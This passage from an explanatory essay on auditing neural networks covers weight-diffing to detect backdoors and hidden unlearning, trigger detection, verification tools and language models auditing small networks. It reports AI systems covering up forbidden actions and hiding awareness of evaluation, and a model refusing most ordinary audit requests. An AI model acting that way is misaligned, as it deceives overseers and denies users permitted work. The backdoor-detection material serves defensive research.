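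The number of connections makes this much harder than describing neurons one at a time. If each of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on a token depended on only ten others, there would be nearly three million connections to explain for that token. A description that recovers 73% of one neuron's effect may be good enough to say what the neuron is for, but the errors in thousands of such descriptions could add up to a program that behaves very differently from the model. ARC's researchers wrote precise formulas for five neurons in AlgZoo's 432-weight network but could not explain the whole network.

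Researchers also have no agreed way to decide where one circuit ends and another begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that this is the main problem and that researchers often treat it as an implementation detail. In the Pythia models, for example, repeated searches for one behaviour returned different circuits that worked equally well. Readable neurons would make each circuit easier to understand, but researchers would still not know which one to report.

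### Finding what finetuning changed

When a developer has finetuned a model, meaning trained it further on a smaller set of data, an auditor can narrow the audit to what the extra training changed, without having to understand the original model. Anthropic explains model diffing, the search for differences between two models, by comparing it to how programmers review an update to a large program. The programmers read only the changed lines, which a diff tool finds for them.

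Finetuning may change every weight a little, so a list of changed weights would be useless. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. They use models with known faults that researchers had deliberately trained in. Some have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Others misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or have picked up preferences from data that seems unrelated to those preferences.

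Shone and Dunlap first look for the neurons behind the trained behaviour and then build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. Descriptions of the base model's neurons therefore remain useful for auditing the finetuned model. They also report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

Researchers applied the same comparison to models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, some through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. Testing only a model's answers could easily miss this, because the model may answer wrongly whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

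*Watch the Weights* (2025) tests a method for detecting trained-in behaviour from weights without the finetuning data. The method finds the main directions in which finetuning changed the weights, then flags prompts whose activations lie strongly along them. It detected 100% of the uses of a backdoor and 91% of the questions about content that a model had supposedly unlearned, with few false alarms.

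A more specific method looks for the trigger itself. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the auditor subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score high after any finetuning because of how the base model represents them. The auditor therefore calculates the same scores for pairs of harmless finetuned models and compares:

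adjusted score = (suspect's score − average harmless score) / standard deviation of harmless scores

Suppose a token scores 8 in the suspect model and averages 7.5 in harmless models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its adjusted score is 1. Another token scores 5, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its adjusted score is 10 and it is more likely to be the trigger. The auditor never has to run the suspect model. Running the base model on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and the results can be reused for every later suspect model. A trigger that is a general topic, with no token common to all its examples, would presumably be harder to find this way.

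All these methods require a reference that the auditor trusts. If the base model already had the behaviour, the two models would share it and the comparison would not reveal it. Researchers at OpenAI note that even the features whose activations differ most between two models need not cause the behaviour in question. They use the differences only to draw up a shortlist, then strengthen or weaken each feature on it while the model writes, and have another model grade the results.

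The success rates may also be too optimistic, because they come from faults that researchers installed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) warns that such faults may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally or that someone has tried to conceal. The researchers finetuned a reference model to match the suspect model's activations, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed sharply. Training the suspect model to suppress these differences consistently weakened its backdoor, but they tried this with only one backdoor. The researchers also found that one model's activations diverged on topics that are politically sensitive in China. This showed that the divergence came from the model's later training, but not that anyone intended it.

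### What developers now want from interpretability

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey (2026), first author of the addition study, described a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into readable components. It now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, he wrote. It mainly wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs.

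Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. These reasons do not show that a full translation is impossible. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The paper's first listed author, Neel Nanda, had helped reverse-engineer modular addition. The team made its decision before Cammarata's essay, so it was not a judgement on his claim about neurons.

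One of Anthropic's newer tools describes a model's activations in words, without using circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The more accurate the rebuilt activation, the more information the description must contain. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

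The training rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being faithful, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. An auditor can learn from such a description roughly what a model represents at one moment, like the value of a variable while a program runs, but not which step produced that value or which step will use it.

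## How these audits compare with the verification of code

Engineers can sometimes prove what a whole program of ordinary code does on every input. A well-known example is the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program on the machine may do, so a mistake in it can compromise everything else.

### The seL4 kernel

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C code, but not the assembly or the code that starts the machine. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. People wrote it by hand and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years.

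The proof connects several levels. The top level is an abstract specification of what each kernel operation must do. An executable specification below it fills in the details, and the C code comes below that. The proof shows that each level does only what the level above allows. So if the abstract specification never lets a program change memory it has no permission to change, the C code never does either.

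An audit of a network has similar levels: a specification of the task, an extracted program and the weights. Solvers can check the program against the specification, as Lee and colleagues did, but connecting the program to the weights is harder.

Every proof rests on assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* points out that faults can still occur in them. But people deciding whether to trust the system can examine a short list of specific assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. One assumption is that the hardware behaves as expected, which a cosmic ray could violate. The seL4 developers acknowledge that no proof gives absolute guarantees about the physical world. They chose the proof assistant Isabelle partly because only a small part of its code has to be correct for its proofs to be trustworthy. An audit based on interventions requires trusting much more, including the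 alignment map and the choice of inputs.

### Checking a binary against its source

A proof about C code doesn't cover mistakes the compiler makes when it translates the code into machine instructions. The developers of the C compiler CompCert addressed this by proving the compiler correct for every program. Translation validation instead checks each binary against its source, without verifying the compiler. The seL4 team used this method to extend its proof to the binary on some types of processor. Its software converts both the machine instructions and the C code into mathematical descriptions, then uses solvers to prove that the two match piece by piece.

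Suppose the source code adds up a list of n numbers and counts them with a variable i, which goes from 0 up to n. The compiler produces instructions that add the same numbers in the same order but count down from n to 0 in a register r. To compare the two, the validator needs a relation between their states:

r = n − i, and the two running totals are equal

This is true at the start, when i is 0 and r is n. Each pass through the loops raises i by one, lowers r by one and adds the same number to both totals, so the relation stays true. Both loops stop at the same time, because r is 0 exactly when i is n. The final totals are therefore equal for lists of any length.

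Translation validation is the closest counterpart in software to checking a program against a network. It uses a relation that specifies which part of the machine's state stands for which variable, as an alignment map does for a network. ARC found a correspondence of the same form in its 432-weight network, where two neurons add up to the largest number so far.

Auditing a network is harder because a network has no source code. A validator starts with a program that the binary is supposed to match, and the compiler can record where it put each variable. An auditor has to find both the program and the map from its variables to the network, and several different pairs may pass the same tests. The relation between r and i holds exactly, but ARC's running maximum is only approximate, so a proof would have to bound how much the errors grow from step to step.

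Translation validation also differs from these audits in its aim, since it compares intermediate states only to prove that the results match. If a compiler replaced the loop with another method that always gave the same total, the binary would still be correct. An audit of a network's procedure would have to report a disagreement if the network made the same replacement.

### Specifications, parts and updates

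The developers of seL4 wrote a specification for it, but a neural network's developers supply training examples and an objective, which don't specify what the network should do on most inputs. An auditor can specify the task of finding a maximum in one line, but nobody can specify everything a language model is supposed to do. Without a specification, an audit can show that a program describes the network, but not that the network behaves as it should.

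A programming language defines what each statement does, and programmers choose variable names that help readers. A network's additions and multiplications are just as well defined, but an auditor has to infer what its activations represent.

Results about parts of a program can also be combined, because once someone has proved what a function does, every other part of the program can rely on the result. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that this makes proofs much easier to find. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each extra symbol, a proof of 40 symbols is one of about a trillion candidates, while two separate proofs of 20 symbols require a search through only about two million. Networks are harder to divide this way. In the compact proofs for maximum-finding networks, the worst-case errors of separate parts added up to far more than the real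 error.

When developers update the kernel, they have to repair the proofs that depend on the changed code but can keep the rest. Finetuning a network invalidates any bound proved for the old weights, but auditors can still reuse much of the work if the check is automatic. Just as translation validation can be rerun on a new binary, the verifier in a compact proof can be rerun on new weights with the old explanation. If the bound stays high, the explanation still fits; otherwise, someone has to look for a new one.

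### Bounds on a network's outputs

In the separate field of network verification, researchers prove properties of networks without explaining how the networks work. They check whether a network's output meets a condition for every input in a given region. For example, the region might contain every image that differs from a photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and the condition might be that the network gives all these images the same label.

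Suppose a network computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and we want to prove that y is never more than 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Each ReLU is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. This method ignores the fact that the two ReLUs can't both be large at once. Linear bound propagation takes this into account by putting a straight line above each ReLU:

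ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2

When we add the two lines, x cancels out and y is at most 1, which proves the claim.

In larger networks, the straight lines are often too loose as well. Branch and bound then divides the region into pieces, such as negative and positive x. In each piece, one ReLU is always off and the other passes its input through unchanged, so the bounds become exact. The tool continues until it has proved the claim for every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

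The best tools in this year's competition combined these two methods, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows how many questions the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled in some of the tests:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
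| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its questions let only one pixel change. The transformer questions let every pixel change by 1/255 of its range, and those that an older method could easily settle had been removed. Transformers also contain more kinds of operations that are hard to bound. Even for this test, the transformers had to be limited to two or three layers, and their layer normalization had to be replaced with a simpler operation.

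Verification tools can themselves be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That result is hard to judge because most images with counterexamples had been left out, so a tool that reported proofs too readily would be hard to detect. ACT returned ten incorrect results in other tests. Rounding is also a problem, because a counterexample very close to the boundary may count as valid on one computer and not on another. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs for others to check, as Isabelle's users already do.

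Language models are still difficult to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to check whether its next token stays the same when the activations for a text change slightly. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the 50 texts for changes of up to 0.002, but some certificates were apparently false. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no false certificates. Because the factor was chosen based on tests, the certificates are good evidence but weaker than a proof.

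Even a perfect verifier would show only that a network has a certain property, not which procedure it uses. Networks that compare, sort or weigh the numbers in a list could all satisfy the same property. The verifier calculates with the weights, but it returns only a proof, a counterexample or no decision. That may be enough if someone can state the right property for the whole domain. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a few regions can cover much of what it might encounter, whereas a certificate for inputs close to one photograph doesn't cover a different photograph.

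### Checking each answer

People can often check an answer without knowing how a system found it. If a network answers 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, 7, a few lines of code can confirm that 9 is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. If the code withholds every answer that fails this test, users never receive a wrong maximum. On average, the code would withhold a maximum-finding network's answer for about one list in 1,250.

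Machine-checked proofs work the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs for seL4, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. Isabelle checked each proof, and any proof with a placeholder for a missing step counted as a failure. People can trust the proofs that passed without understanding the model. The model also explained each step in words, but Isabelle does not check these explanations, so they could be as unreliable as Claude's account of how it adds.

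The checker can be far simpler than the system that finds the answer. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python program that can check any proof written in the formal language MetaMath. A person could review that program line by line, even if the proofs came from a model that nobody understands.

This approach needs a precise test for a correct answer, which doesn't exist for many tasks people give language models, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Even a precise test can be incomplete. For instance, a proof that a program sorts lists correctly would not rule out that the program also sends them to a stranger.

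### Replacing the network with verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro want to remove neural networks from powerful AI systems before deployment. Networks would learn useful algorithms during training, and other AI tools would turn these into proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and block any code without one. People would write the specifications with help from AI.

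They argue that this need not make AI systems less capable. In their view, the strength of neural networks is that they learn easily, because training can improve them through many small adjustments to their weights. Searching for a program is much harder because it requires trying separate alternatives. But once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary code might run it just as efficiently.

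An AI system could write down what it knows as code, much as a scientist turns an intuition into a formula, or a second system could extract the algorithm from the first one's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that the first approach might require human-level intelligence, which could come too late to help with safety.

*Opening the AI Black Box*, which Tegmark co-wrote, presents MIPS as a small step towards the second way. It also reports that GPT-4 Turbo, writing the code directly, solved 30 of the 62 tasks, only two fewer than MIPS, including 11 that MIPS failed. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so this approach now seems easier for tasks with short programs. Extraction would be most useful for abilities that nobody knows how to program, but nobody has yet extracted a program for one of these from a large model.

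This is also the main weakness in the argument that capability would not suffer, which assumes that the network's algorithm has a manageable description. If an ability depends on a huge number of heuristics, code that reproduced it might be as large as the weights and no easier to verify.

Writing the specification is also difficult. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct is hard to formalise. They suggest starting with more precise requirements, for instance that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

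Some objections predate the proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. It also includes the suspicion that it is probably impossible to prove any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system. This seems too strong, since tools can prove some very narrow properties of a network with 138 million parameters. But proving that an AI system is safe in an unpredictable world would be much harder.

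Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. For a computer with a finite number of states, every true property has a proof in principle, because one could check every state. But that proof might be far too long to write, so failing to find one doesn't show that a violation exists.

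Audits of networks have their own limit, because theory shows that some deliberately planted behaviours cannot be detected by any efficient inspection, even of the weights.

### What an audit report should state

Regulators increasingly ask for evidence about what goes on inside AI systems. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, many of which require evidence on matters such as hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a certain ability, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the tests produces the same results as a model without one. The position paper adds that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide this evidence by itself.

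Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial with narrow claims, such as that a model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with biological weapons. The developer would provide three kinds of evidence:

- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether a request is of this kind
- an intervention that identifies which parts the model needs in order to refuse
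- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. The probe would have to rank a positive example above a negative one in at least 95% of pairs. The verifier would repeat the analysis within a fixed computing budget, inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret, and publish the result even if the analysis failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller interventions are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of tests is not yet feasible for models above 405 billion. This evidence would support a claim about the model's internals, but it would not establish what procedure the model follows. For example, a probe can show that a model recognises a request for a weapon, but not how it decides to refuse.

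Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that researchers should develop shared guidelines and revise them in public. They cite the dispute over how networks combine permutations as one reason. They also describe a hypothetical audit of a study on a model that flags possible heart attacks. In the study, researchers copy activations from a clear case into an altered one and measure how much the probability of the answer "urgent" rises. The auditors can reproduce the results but reject the conclusion because the rise in probability is the wrong measure.

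For example, suppose "urgent" has a score of 1, "not urgent" has 2 and an irrelevant third answer has 3. Softmax gives "urgent" a probability of 9%. If the intervention lowers the third score to 0 and changes nothing else, the probability of "urgent" rises to 24%, although "not urgent" still leads it by one point. By this measure, the component looks important, but it has no effect on the choice between the two diagnoses.

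Both papers imply that another team should be able to repeat an audit and reach its own verdict. For a claim about a network's procedure, the report would have to cover at least these points:

| Point | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | The exact weights, the inputs covered and how the auditor chose them | A high average hides failures on unusual inputs, such as seven copies of the number 4 |
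| Tolerance | How much disagreement the claim allows, and by which measure, fixed before the tests | The auditor can choose a measure or threshold after seeing which one the explanation passes |
| Alignment map | Which activations stand for which variables, how complex the map may be, and how it scores on an untrained network | The map performs the computation that the auditor attributes to the network |
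| Rivals tested | Which other programs the auditor tried, and which tests could tell them apart | A different procedure would have passed the same tests |
| Unexplained remainder | How much of the behaviour the program leaves out, on which inputs, and whether the network still works without the explained parts | A second route to the answer goes unnoticed |
| Access | Whether the auditor had the weights, the activations, the training data or only the outputs, and whether others can get the same | Nobody can repeat the audit |

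Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A developer could also train a model to pass the checklist. Seth and Sankarapu give the example of a model with a representation that a probe can easily read but that the model doesn't use to make decisions. Testing rival explanations and examining what the claim leaves unexplained offer some protection, because both require the auditor to look beyond the evidence that fits the claim.

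### Language models as auditors

Language models can already carry out some audits of small networks. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. They planted a relationship in some of the data, such as a laboratory value that raised the risk only above a threshold. They gave the networks to GPT-6 Astra and four other GPT models, with either no tools or a tool for running calculations.

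Without tools, Astra became less reliable as the networks grew, and at 3,457 weights it found the planted relationship in only four of six attempts. With the calculation tool, it found the relationship in all 39 attempts, including those on the largest networks. It also raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks without a planted relationship.

In another test, the researchers simulated a hospital record that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. A network trained on these data underestimated the group's risk, so that a patient with a 50% risk would appear to have a risk of about 17%. With the calculation tool, Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six attempts. On a comparable network without the bias, it raised one false alarm in six.

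Astra did equally well when the tool let it query the network but hid the weights. Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered for these audits and access to the weights did not. This makes sense for the questions they asked, which concern the network's mapping from inputs to outputs. Someone who can query a smooth network with 11 to 20 inputs as often as they like can learn that mapping. Queries alone would not show which of several procedures computes it, and they could easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

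A simple script also found the affected group. It took less than a second, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. However, the researchers knew what kind of group they had planted when they wrote the script, while Astra had to design its own search. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would benefit more from Astra.

The wording of the task had a large effect on how often Astra declined it. With a one-sentence general instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network without tools, often because the request didn't define what counted as a distortion. With a longer instruction to choose a reasonable definition and continue, it declined none of 24.

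Repairs were less successful than audits. The researchers asked Astra to raise the log-odds of death by exactly 1.6 for the affected group and leave everyone else unchanged. No network of this kind can do that, because its output changes smoothly with age and can't jump at 65, so it must be wrong by at least 0.8 for some patients near that age. When the request stated no tolerance, Astra minimized the largest error by adding 0.8 to every patient's log-odds in all three attempts.
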